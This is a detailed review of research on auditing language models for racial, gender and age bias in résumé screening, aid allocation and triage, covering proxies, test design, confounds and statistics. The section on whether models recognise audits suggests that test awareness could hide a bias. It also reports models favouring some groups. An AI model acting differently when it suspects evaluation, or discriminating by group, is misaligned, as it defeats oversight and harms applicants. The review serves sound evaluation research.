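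A résumé without gender clues may still be useful for finding good candidates. The screening model was trained on employers' past callbacks, so if those employers favoured men, some of the accuracy was lost because the model could no longer copy their bias. The final gender score of 0.54 is probably too low, because the researchers did not retrain BigBird after each deletion, and a retrained classifier might have detected other clues in the remaining words.

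### When the model that writes the résumé adds the clue

Applicants now use language models to write résumés, and this can add new clues to the applicant's group. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, 2026) started with 30 real profiles, without names or gender, from a German job-matching company. They paired each profile with 40 names, ten each of German male, German female, Turkish male and Turkish female names, and had language models write a German résumé for each pair. Each model wrote 1,200 résumés, and for each profile the instructions differed only in the name.

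The researchers then removed the names and merged words that mark gender. For example, "Beraterin" (female consultant) became "Berater", and "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" (male and female specialist) became a single combined form. They trained a simple classifier on the remaining words and tested it on résumés from profiles not used in training. It identified the gender of the original name 83 percent of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 88 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67 percent for Qwen3 8B.

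The most reliable clue was "Fachkraft", a word for a specialist of either gender, which all three models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini preferred "Fachmann" and Gemini preferred "Profi". Merging "Fachmann" with "Fachfrau" did not hide this difference, because "Fachkraft" remained a separate word. The classifier used only about five to eleven words per model, so merging more words might remove much of the information about gender.

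The résumés for men and women were similar in length and used similar numbers of agentic and communal words, so the usual checks on length and tone would not have revealed the clue. The same three models recovered ethnicity much less accurately, at 50 to 52 percent.

### Languages, activities and hobbies

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested personal details that usually remain after an employer removes names. They collected 100 job advertisements in Singapore that did not ask for a particular language or ethnicity and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a résumé for each. The résumés had small weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience, so that scores could rise.

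The researchers then added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian, in the study's terms) and one of two genders. A Chinese man might speak Mandarin, belong to a robotics club and build his own computers, while a Malay woman might speak Malay and teach traditional dance to children. Each job had 41 résumés, five for each of the eight groups and one without the section, for a total of 4,100.

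When the researchers asked models to guess the group from stereotypes, macro-F1 ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. The scores are high partly because the researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details. The 32 professionals in Singapore who took the same test did about as well. After reading the full section, they never mistook one ethnicity for another, though they couldn't decide in 6 of 160 cases. Their F1 score for gender was 0.96, but they declined to answer in 22.5 percent of cases, so the score must exclude those cases.

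The table shows what Gemini 3 Flash could infer as the section grew.

| Details on the résumé | Ethnicity, macro-F1 | Gender, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |

The languages listed on a résumé were enough to reveal ethnicity, while gender became clear only from several weaker clues together. But every résumé with activities or hobbies also listed languages, so the test can't show how much activities or hobbies alone would reveal about ethnicity.

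Chen and Xiao filled this gap in *Beyond the Name*. They wrote 20 base profiles for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in total, all listing English as the only language. The versions differed only in the text about community involvement, activities and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background with clues at three levels of clarity.

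Nine open-weight models identified the intended background in 75.7 percent of cases on average. With the clearest clues, all nine were right every time. With the faintest, their accuracy ranged from 8.6 to 69.0 percent, compared with 20 percent for random guessing among five groups. The average therefore depends heavily on the researchers' mix of clear and faint clues. Deleting the language line does not make a résumé anonymous, but a real résumé with few personal details might reveal much less than the average suggests.

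### Do these details change the decision?

Tan and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two hiring tasks. In the first, a model compared a résumé with the extra section to the same résumé without it, and picked one or declared a tie, which counted as half a win. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders. In the second, the model scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often at least one of a group's five versions got the highest score for the job.

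Versions suggesting a Chinese man did best overall in both tasks. Chinese and Caucasian versions generally ranked above Malay and Indian ones. In the scoring task, men's versions ranked above women's in all four ethnic groups, but in direct comparisons they did so only for Chinese and Caucasian candidates. The gap between a model's best and worst groups averaged 6.5 percentage points in direct comparisons and 6.3 points in the rate of reaching the highest score. Asking for a short explanation before each answer did not reliably narrow the gap. In direct comparisons, it narrowed in nine models and widened in nine.

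An employer might reasonably value some of these details, such as membership in a robotics club, which may show technical skill. Tan and colleagues accept this, but argue that the relevance of such details can't explain the whole pattern, because the ethnic groups ranked in a similar order in very different jobs. The table shows how often each group's versions beat the résumé without the extra section.

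| Type of job | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | 59.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Mostly women | 63.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Balanced | 64.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |

The Chinese versions kept their lead in jobs such as nursing and preschool teaching, which suggests that technical hobbies were not the reason for it. The results for gender depended more on the job. Chinese men ranked first in 15 of the 18 models for balanced jobs and in 12 for jobs held mostly by men, but in only four for jobs held mostly by women. The models may have matched either the hobbies or the candidate's gender to the job.

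The researchers also responded by repeating the direct comparisons with four models, adding only the line about languages. The Chinese version had the highest win rate in all four, and the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 points in Mistral Small 3.2 to 13.3 points in GPT-5 mini. The test rules out activities and hobbies as the cause. The number of languages doesn't explain the result either, because the Caucasian versions listed three and most of the others only two. But the models may have treated Mandarin as a skill, since about three quarters of Singapore's population is Chinese and the language could be useful in a job even if the advertisement doesn't mention it.

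Résumé length is also an unlikely explanation. It had almost no correlation with success in the direct comparisons, and longer résumés scored slightly lower in the scoring task.

### When one résumé has an extra section

Every win rate in the previous table is above 50 percent. The models can't have been biased in favour of every ethnic group, so they must have liked something about the extra section itself. Roughly,

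win rate = 50% + effect of having the section + effect of the group's details

In balanced jobs, the Indian versions won 58.0 percent of the time against the résumé without the section, an apparent advantage of 8 points over an even split. But their win rate was 6.8 points lower than that of the Chinese versions. The comparison between groups is more informative about bias because both versions have the section, so its effect cancels if it is about the same for each group.

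Tan and colleagues left the section out of the baseline because almost any language or hobby is linked to some group, which makes a neutral section hard to write. Chen and Xiao wrote a group-neutral section anyway. When they forced models to choose between a résumé with a section and one without, résumés with the neutral section won 64.8 percent of the time, and those with sections that suggested a background won 58.8 to 63.4 percent. Every background therefore appears to help when compared with no section, by 8.8 to 13.4 points above an even split, but to hurt when compared with the neutral section, by 1.4 to 6.0 points.

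Adding even one line can have a large effect. In the test that added only languages, GPT-5 mini preferred the least successful group's résumé to the one without a language line about 76 percent of the time. The length check could not detect this effect because every résumé with a win rate contained the added text, so the check could show only whether a slightly longer section did better than a slightly shorter one.

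### Forced choices and ties

Chen and Xiao also compared candidates from minority backgrounds with Anglo candidates. When the models had to pick one, they chose the minority candidates 0.39 times as often as the Anglo candidates, or in about 28 of every 100 choices. The disparity disappeared when the models could declare a tie. With that option, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94 percent of the time in the comparisons with and without the extra section.

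Suitability scores were also almost the same for minority and Anglo versions, differing by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Yes-or-no shortlisting decisions were less informative, because most of the models accepted every candidate.

Chen and Xiao regard the 0.39 ratio as an artefact of the forced choice, and point out that the models strongly favoured the candidate listed first. But that preference cancels out when each pair appears in both orders, so something else must have decided the close cases. It could have been a slight preference for Anglo candidates, or a small difference in how well the researchers wrote the texts, since each background had only two texts at each level of clarity.

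Allowing ties hides a slight preference without removing it, and an employer with one interview slot has to choose. The scores are better evidence than the ties that any preference was very small. But the 0.13-point limit applies only to an effect shared across the comparisons, so larger effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

The groups' scores in the two studies differ less than the headline results suggest. In the Singapore study, a group's average score was usually within about 2 percent of the model's overall average. Counting only the highest score for each job makes such differences larger, because a résumé that scores one point below the highest counts as a failure.

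In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues avoided the problem of the missing section by adding a line to both résumés in a pair. They reworded a résumé to make two equally qualified copies, then gave each an award or a role in an organisation. For a software job, a Black woman might be "Chair, Black Women in Computer Science Initiative", and a white man "Chair, European Computer Science Society". In other pairs, only the names indicated the group. Nine models compared the copies and could decline to choose.

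The table shows how often the models chose a candidate from each group over an equally qualified one from another group.

| Candidate | Group signalled by name | Group signalled by award or role |
|---|---|---|
| Black man | 11% | 24% |
| Black woman | 12% | 25% |
| White man | 10% | 14% |
| White woman | 11% | 22% |

The groups fared almost equally when names identified them, but when awards and roles did, the models made more choices overall and white men benefited least. Race and gender may not be the only reason, because the white men's lines included an award from a "European Men's Professional Association", which sounds much less familiar than an association of Black professionals or women engineers. A model might rate the award lower as an achievement, or penalise the profile because of the organisation itself.

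When allowed to decline, Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 95 percent of the equally qualified pairs for software jobs, but when it had to choose, it selected the groups at unequal rates. GPT-5 showed almost no difference when it had to choose, so forcing a choice does not always produce a gap.

### Why recoverability is necessary but not sufficient

If a model sees only the text without names, its decisions can't differ between groups unless the text reveals the group to some extent. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, prove this by using the decisions themselves to guess the group. Suppose a model accepts 50 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. Someone who guesses that every accepted candidate belongs to A and every rejected candidate to B will be right about 50 percent of A and 60 percent of B. The average is 55 percent, which is 5 points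 above chance. In general,

average accuracy = 50% + (difference in acceptance rates) / 2

If even the best possible classifier reaches only 52 percent, the difference in acceptance rates can be at most 4 points, but that can still matter a great deal for a competitive job. If the model accepts 4 percent of group A and 2 percent of group B, guessing A for accepted candidates and B for rejected ones is right only 51 percent of the time, although candidates from A are twice as likely to be accepted. An accuracy close to chance, like the 52 percent for ethnicity in Gemini's German résumés, therefore doesn't rule out a serious disparity. A better classifier might also have found more information in those résumés.

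But high recoverability only makes a disparity possible. A model might be able to infer gender perfectly from a list of hobbies but score candidates only on years of experience. If men and women have equal experience, their scores will be equal. Leininger and colleagues therefore describe recoverable information as a prerequisite for bias, not as evidence of it.

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, calls these two properties capacity and use. Capacity is how accurately a proxy can recreate the group, and use means the proxy helps determine the decision. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) similarly requires a proxy to be associated with the group and to causally influence the outcome.

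The recoverability test measures only whether a model can infer the group from a profile. To measure whether the model uses that information, an auditor has to change the feature that reveals the group and see whether the decision changes. A model can be able to identify the group and still make little use of it. In the study by Castleman and colleagues, some résumés stated the group almost outright, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to choose in 98 percent of equally qualified pairs for nursing jobs.

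Even when a feature changes the decision, the reason may be unrelated to the group. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) discusses a narrower definition of proxy discrimination by the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, which covers only features that help prediction because of their link to a protected group. A model that rewards Mandarin meets this definition only if it treats the language as a sign that the candidate is Chinese, rather than as a skill.

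An auditor could test this by adding the Mandarin line to résumés without names and to résumés with names that the model reliably recognises as Malay. Under a Malay name, the line doesn't suggest that the candidate is Chinese. If it still raises the score as much as it does without a name, the increase probably comes from the language skill itself. If most of the increase disappears, the line was probably acting as a proxy for ethnicity.

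## How identical profiles change the model's answers

A model is unlikely to treat a name-swap request as a test if it sees only one version at a time. But if an auditor shows several versions side by side, the model sees identical résumés under different names, which no employer would receive. The model may then treat the candidates equally because their résumés are identical or because the request looks like a test, so its answer is weak evidence of how it ranks candidates whose résumés differ in the usual ways.

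### A reversal in charitable aid

Lukk (2026) argues in *FairFund-Bench* that differences in format explain much of the disagreement between earlier audits. Lukk wrote 75 short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, using about 1.3 million campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe as a guide. Names signalled one of four racial or ethnic groups and one of two genders. Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked groups of two to five appeals, and divided $10,000 among the claimants in each group.

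In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions behind white claimants. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions behind, though this estimate is compatible with zero, and Black claimants showed no clear difference. Asian claimants therefore did better than white claimants in the ratings and worse in the rankings. Both effects are tiny. A gap of 0.067 positions means losing one place in every fifteen rankings.

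The models divided the money more equally when the comparison was more obvious. When the appeals were identical except for names that suggested different races, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. Grok 4.20 was the main exception, splitting the money equally in about a third of these groups. When the appeals also described different situations, the median model split the money equally in 2 percent of groups, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

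Part of this increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the absolute value of each model's gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, and chance alone pushes the average above zero. If an unbiased model's measured gap has a standard error of $100, its expected absolute gap is about $80. Equal splitting removes this noise along with any bias. To measure the noise, an auditor would need groups of varied appeals in which all the names suggest the same race.

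### Four kinds of comparison

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, included such a control when they tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each domain, they took 12 base profiles from *AgentFairBench* (2026), a public benchmark, and showed each profile under the 40 names Lukk had used.

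The models rated every version from 1 to 5. In separate requests, they decided whether to shortlist the applicant, approve the credit or send the patient to urgent care. They also ranked candidates in bundles of four and could declare ties. Each domain had 150 bundles of each of these kinds:

| Bundle | Profiles | Difference the researchers studied |
|---|---|---|
| Open test | Four copies of one profile | Names suggest four different races |
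| Hobby test | Four copies of one profile | A hobby or neighbourhood, with names from one race and gender |
| Disguised test | Four profiles of different quality | Names suggest four different races |
| Placebo | Four profiles of different quality | Arbitrary groups, with names from one race and gender |

The disguised bundles must be balanced, because a group that received stronger profiles would rank higher even if the model were unbiased. Vohra and Ravikiran used a Graeco-Latin square, an arrangement that balances two features at once. In this example, profile 1 is the strongest and profile 4 the weakest.

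| | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle 1 | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| Bundle 2 | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| Bundle 3 | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| Bundle 4 | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Across the four bundles, every group appears once with each profile and once in each position. A model that ranked only by quality would give every group an average rank of 2.5, and so would a model that kept the order of the list. If one group averaged 2.7 over many such sets, the names would be the likely reason. Each bundle on its own still looks like an ordinary set of unequal candidates.

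### Ratings, decisions and rankings

Vohra and Ravikiran compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, and women with men, across three domains and three formats. None of these 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Under that correction, a single standout result needs a p-value below about 0.0014 (0.05/36).

The ratings still favored Black applicants, as Lukk had found, who scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending. Both 95 percent confidence intervals exclude zero. In triage, the difference was only 0.003 points. The hiring advantage is about half of Lukk's 0.09, but each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.045 points, so chance could easily explain the difference between the studies. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the racial gap was just 0.2 percentage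 points.

The models tied all four candidates every time in the open test, but never in the disguised or placebo bundles. They also tied every bundle in the hobby test, so the ties in the open test don't necessarily mean that the models noticed the test and hid a racial preference.

This weakens one of Lukk's arguments. Lukk took equal splitting to be specific to race and gender, because the models rarely split the money equally when appeals gave different reasons for the same need. But many people consider the difference between being laid off and being fired for drinking relevant to aid, and it affected the models' answers too. A hobby is a better comparison because, like race, it should not affect the decision.

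List order had the largest estimated effect in the disguised rankings. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic difference was 0.049 standard deviations. These estimates are too uncertain to show that position mattered more than demographics. Most models that Rozado tested also tended to prefer the first candidate when the outcome was favourable, and an employer who submits one list in a fixed order cannot cancel out this preference.

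Other details of a prompt can also affect bias scores. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5, on multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. The study varied only the format of the answer options and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. On BBQ, one of the two benchmarks, these choices typically explained more than half of the variation in a model's bias score on a topic. The rest was variation between repeated runs, so these choices mattered more than chance. The result doesn't show whether they mattered more than race.

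### A gap caused by the auditors

Vohra and Ravikiran tested two rewordings of their hiring instructions. With one of them, applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than those with white names, a gap almost seven times the size of the advantage that Black names had under the original instructions.

The cause was the schedule for pairing names with applications, not the new wording. Each application in this smaller test appeared under only some of the 40 names, and the schedule accidentally linked certain names to certain applications. Suppose an auditor pairs 12 applications with 40 names by going down both lists together, restarting each list when it ends. Application 1 gets names 1, 13, 25, 37, 9 and so on, but never names 2, 3 or 4, because 12 and 40 are both divisible by 4. If every fourth name is Black, some applications get only Black names and others get none.

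Under the original instructions, the applications now shown with Black names had averaged 2.96 points, and those now shown with white names 3.39. The researchers had introduced a confounder by pairing Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the 0.32-point gap shrank to 0.01. They then repeated the test, showing each application equally often with names from each group, and again found an effect of only about 0.01 points.

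Swapping names cancels out differences in profile content only if each group appears equally often with each profile. An auditor who tests only some of the name-profile combinations can detect an imbalance by comparing the baseline scores of the profiles each group received.

### Which effects the study could exclude

A null result is informative only if the study could have detected a real effect. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the triage rankings from the disguised bundles and tried to recover them.

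| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates followed the sizes of the planted disparities, but the analysis could not distinguish the two smallest from zero. Lukk's ranking penalty was about as small as those two. The check also assumes that a bias has already changed the rankings. If a model slightly prefers white names but the four profiles differ clearly in quality, the preference may never change their order, in which case the analysis could not detect it.

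The researchers also used equivalence tests to determine whether the data ruled out an effect of a certain size, called the margin. Ordinary tests are used to determine whether an effect differs from zero. In an equivalence test, researchers usually check whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within the margin on both sides of zero. Vohra and Ravikiran used margins of 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings, both taken from Lukk's results.

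Their first 150 disguised hiring bundles were too few for a precise answer, so they added 600 more after seeing the initial result. Over all 750, Black candidates ranked 0.008 positions ahead of white candidates, with a standard error of 0.027. The interval is

0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027 = −0.036 to 0.052

Both ends of the interval are closer to zero than 0.067, so the data exclude a Black–white gap of that size in either direction. The interval for hiring ratings runs from about 0.01 to 0.084, which narrowly excludes an advantage of 0.090 but is consistent with a smaller one.

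Small penalties remain possible. In lending and triage, the rankings could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they could have missed a penalty of 0.067. The most precise ranking result, from the 750 hiring bundles, concerns Black applicants, while the 0.067 margin comes from Lukk's result for Asian claimants. Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants, so the hiring result does not contradict Lukk, and a small penalty for Asian job applicants is still possible.

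The intervals also leave out some uncertainty because they don't separately account for variation between repeated runs. Each domain had only 12 base profiles, and the prompts were short and named no employer. Karvonen and Marks found much larger gaps when their prompts described a real company, so the null results may not hold in such settings.

### Could forced ordering explain the reversal?

Vohra and Ravikiran also gave Lukk's original appeals to their five models. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions behind white claimants, and Black claimants scored 0.193 points higher in the ratings. Both estimates have the same direction as Lukk's, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. They suggest that something about the aid appeals may produce the reversal, but they don't show what it is.

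Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties in the rankings, whereas Lukk treated them as invalid answers. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that forcing the models to choose an order may explain part of Lukk's reversal. In *Beyond the Name*, allowing ties removed the gap between Anglo and minority candidates.

Lukk's data give some reason to doubt this explanation. The models broke the rule and tied claimants in 6.8 percent of the groups that varied only race, but in 0.06 percent of the disguised ones. Counting these ties as equal ranks reduced the Asian penalty only from 0.067 to 0.065 positions. Vohra and Ravikiran recalculated the penalty from Lukk's data and also found it larger in the disguised groups (0.075) than in the identical ones (0.050), although models have more reason to tie identical appeals.

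The models might still have tied more often if the instructions had allowed it. Another possible explanation is the quality of the profiles. Vohra and Ravikiran deliberately mixed strong and weak candidates, while the claimants in each of Lukk's racial comparisons had the same kind of reason for their need. A slight preference can more easily change the order of similar candidates. Ranking the same appeals with and without ties allowed, and with smaller and larger differences in need, would separate the two explanations.

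### Does recognising a test change the answer?

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the models recognised the audit by showing them the earlier requests in a new session and asking about their purpose. One version of the question offered five answers, including a test of fairness or demographic bias, and another was open-ended. The table shows how often the models identified a fairness or bias test.

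| Bundle | Multiple choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Open test | 100% | 89% |
| Hobby test | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised test | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo | 74% | 5% |

The models chose the fairness answer for 74 percent of the placebo bundles, which contained no demographic comparison, so the list of answers probably suggested it to them. The answers they gave in their own words are more informative, and indicate that varying the profiles hid the test's purpose well. But a model that recognises a test when asked about it later may not have recognised it while ranking, and even if it did, this may not have affected its ranking.

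The models recognised nearly all of the bundles with identical profiles as tests, so the experiment cannot show whether recognition caused the ties. A simpler explanation is that tying identical applications was correct, since the instructions allowed equal ranks for applications of equal priority.

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, made the purpose of a prompt more obvious without showing the models identical profiles. They asked six older open models for words to describe a person with a feature such as long hair or a moustache. When the prompt mentioned gender or read more like a test question, the models became more likely to choose "they" and less likely to choose "he". The models may have learned that neutral language is common in texts that discuss gender, and Gao and Kreiss do not conclude that they detected the test.

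Suggesting a patient's race through a name instead of stating it does not necessarily reveal a hidden bias. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) expected that models might treat patients equally when a case stated their race, but not when only a name suggested it. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, showing one patient at a time. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. On cases written by clinicians, the pain ratings were equivalent to within a quarter of a point out of 10 in 237 of 238 comparisons. The evidence on treatment was weaker because their smaller first study could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

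Bias scores can also change while recognition stays nearly the same. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated the hiring ratings in two models with reasoning switched on, so the models worked through the task before answering. The advantage for Black applicants fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points, while the share of requests the models identified as fairness tests went from 64 to 62 percent. With only two models and wide margins of error, the drop in the advantage could be due to chance. If it is real, greater recognition cannot explain it. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that lower scores with reasoning may reflect less bias or only a different response to that particular test.

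A more direct experiment would keep the prompt the same and change how often the model recognizes that it is being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) does this by steering a model's internal calculations. In QwQ, a reasoning model, steering lowered the rate of evaluation awareness on one set of prompts from 17.7 to 0.81 percent, or raised it to 57.9 percent. An auditor could apply the same method to Vohra and Ravikiran's open test. If the models still tied every candidate with awareness near zero, the identical profiles would be enough to explain the ties. If they began to rank candidates by race, that would mean awareness of the test had been hiding a bias.

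## Adjusting statistically when profiles differ

Vohra and Ravikiran could trace their false gap to its cause because they had each application under several names. This isn't possible with records of real applicants, who each applied once, under one name. If the women's biographies also differ from the men's in length, tone and past employers, the auditor has to separate the effect of gender from the effects of those other differences.

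Auditors can write the profiles themselves and assign the content at random, or they can measure the content of existing profiles and adjust for it with a regression. Random assignment works if the content is independent of the name and the sample is large enough for chance differences to even out. Regression works only if the auditor accurately measures every feature that both affects the score and differs between the groups, and uses a formula that describes these effects correctly.

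An auditor who can still run the model may need neither method, because redacting real applications and inserting new names, as Gaebler and colleagues did, gives the direct effect. The auditor needs regression when only past scores are available, or when the goal is to measure the gap that remains between equally qualified people whose profiles differ in other ways.

### Why random content needs no controls

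In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An and colleagues summarise their experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés. They assigned work experience, education and skills at random and chose names to signal race and gender. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then scored the résumés from 0 to 100. The table shows how much GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score for each group differed from its average for white men.

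| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.223 | +0.379 |
| Men | 0 | −0.303 |

If the four groups are equally large, women lead men by 0.45 points on average. Black candidates trail white candidates by only 0.07 points, because the advantage of Black women nearly cancels the disadvantage of Black men. Reporting race and gender separately would have hidden most of the penalty for Black men.

All five models, which are now old, scored women higher, and most scored Black men below white men. These differences are small but matter near a cut-off. If an employer advanced the roughly 35 percent of applicants who scored at least 80, GPT-3.5 Turbo would advance Black women 1.7 percentage points more often than white men, and Black men 1.4 percentage points less often. GPT-3.5 also favoured women in the audit by Gaebler and colleagues, but not in the one by Gao and colleagues.

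No two groups in this experiment had the same résumés, yet the comparison is fair without any adjustment. The difference between the average scores of women and men is

difference = effect of gender + (average effect of women's content − average effect of men's content)

Random assignment makes the part in brackets zero on average, even for unmeasured features, but in any one sample it will differ from zero by chance. With about 90,000 résumés per group and an assumed standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups is 10 × √(2/90,000) = 0.047 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 0.303-point penalty for Black men. If a name swap produced paired scores with a correlation of 0.95, it would reach the same precision with about 4,500 base profiles.

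Auditors can also make the estimate more precise by adding controls, as in this regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ × woman + β₂ × length + β₃ × sentiment + β₄ × employer + error

Here "woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, "length" is the number of words in the profile, "sentiment" is a score from a tool such as VADER, and "employer" is 1 if the candidate has worked for a prestigious company. In practice an auditor would use a separate term for each type of employer. β₁ is the difference in score between a woman and a man whose profiles have the same length, sentiment and type of employer.

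When the content is random, adding the controls doesn't change what β₁ measures, but it reduces the margin of error. If length, sentiment and employer explain 75 percent of the variation in scores, a quarter of the variance remains, so the margin of error halves. Without the controls, the auditor would need four times as many résumés to get the same margin.

Randomizing résumé content can produce implausible careers, such as a chief accountant with no training in accounting. It also removes the links between demographic group and résumé content that exist among real applicants. An experiment like the one by An and colleagues can therefore estimate how a model responds to a name, but not how much women or Black applicants lose because their real résumés differ.

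### Different candidates for the same job

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, made their random profiles more realistic by drawing job titles, skills and degree subjects from separate distributions for each of 76 occupations. They based these distributions on more than 600 million job advertisements and nearly 100 million online career profiles. For each occupation they made ten comparisons, and in each one the model had to choose which of two different candidates to call back for a vacancy.

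One candidate in each pair stayed the same. The other appeared in eight versions, one for each combination of Black or white, male or female, and under 35 or over 45. Names indicated race and gender, and the graduation year indicated age. Each model compared every version with the fixed competitor 20 times, ten in each order, for a total of 76 × 10 × 8 × 20 = 121,600 requests per model.

The two candidates may differ in quality, so Bone and colleagues measured how much better one of them matched the vacancy:

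q = s(vacancy, tested candidate) − s(vacancy, competitor)

where s is the similarity between two texts according to an embedding model. If the tested candidate's job title has a similarity of 0.8 with the vacancy and the competitor's has 0.6, q is 0.2. They calculated such differences for job titles, degrees and skills, and included them in a regression of the callback rate on race, gender, age and occupation.

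The demographic comparison is fair because the tested candidate has the same jobs and skills in all eight versions and faces the same competitor each time, not because of these controls. This makes q identical for the Black and white versions, so it cancels, as in a name swap. With a complete set of results, leaving q out would give the same estimates for race, gender and age. The controls show how strongly a model responds to qualifications, which differ between pairs.

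The main results concern age. Bone and colleagues tested ten open models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they intend. After post-training, the models were 3.6 percent less likely to call back older applicants than before, and the shift occurred in eight of the ten. But age is harder to isolate than a name. An older applicant with the same listed jobs and skills has had more years to acquire them, so a model might be penalising slower career progress as well as age.

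The post-trained models were better at selecting candidates by their qualifications and agreed with each other more. As a result, the share of applicants they consistently rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. That share ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across demographic groups, mainly because of age. An audit of a single model cannot detect this problem because it doesn't show whether other models would reject the same applicants.

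### When the same qualification counts differently

The coefficient β₁ is a single number, so the regression assumes that being a woman changes the score by the same amount at every length, sentiment and employer. To drop this assumption for employers, an auditor can add a term for the interaction:

β₅ × woman × employer

β₅ measures how much more, or less, a prestigious employer adds to a woman's score than to a man's. In the earlier example of a famous software company, which added 5 points less under group B names, the coefficient for group B would be −5.

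In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) used statistical interactions to test how Gemini 2.0 Flash evaluates freelance software developers in France. They work for Malt, a freelance marketplace, and based their artificial profiles on its data. The profiles varied in skills, experience, daily rate, platform reputation, education, past employers and willingness to work remotely or part-time. First names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. The researchers excluded Arab women because there were too few among the platform's developers.

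Hoffmann and colleagues used a full factorial design, which contains every combination of the chosen values, instead of drawing these features at random. No feature is correlated with any other, even by chance. They combined 10,800 profiles with 16 project descriptions and had the model rate each of the 172,800 pairs three times on a 10-point scale, where 2.5 meant a 25 percent probability of hiring.

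The average effects of the names were almost zero, at +0.002 points for women and +0.001 for Arab men, and neither was statistically significant. Having too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, and having no reputation on the platform lowered it by 1.2. However, these penalties differed slightly between groups. The table compares Arab men with European men who have the same profile.

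| Profile | Gap for Arab men |
|---|---|
| Strong match with a strong reputation | −0.026 |
| The same, but with too little experience | −0.026 + 0.071 = +0.045 |
| The same, but with no completed projects or badge | −0.026 − 0.068 = −0.094 |

The average gap of +0.001 therefore combines small advantages and disadvantages. Similar differences appeared for women, who lost more than men for charging a low daily rate but less for charging a high one. The model also seemed to penalise women less than men for a lack of experience, and more for past work in a different industry.

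Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies fundamentally different criteria to different groups, which is too strong for effects of this size. A gap of 0.094 points is less than one percentage point in the probability of hiring. A simple sum of separate effects explained 90 percent of the variation in scores, and a more flexible model that allowed interactions explained only 93 percent. They also write that weak signals hurt minority candidates more. This fits their results on reputation, but a lack of experience hurt Arab men less than European men.

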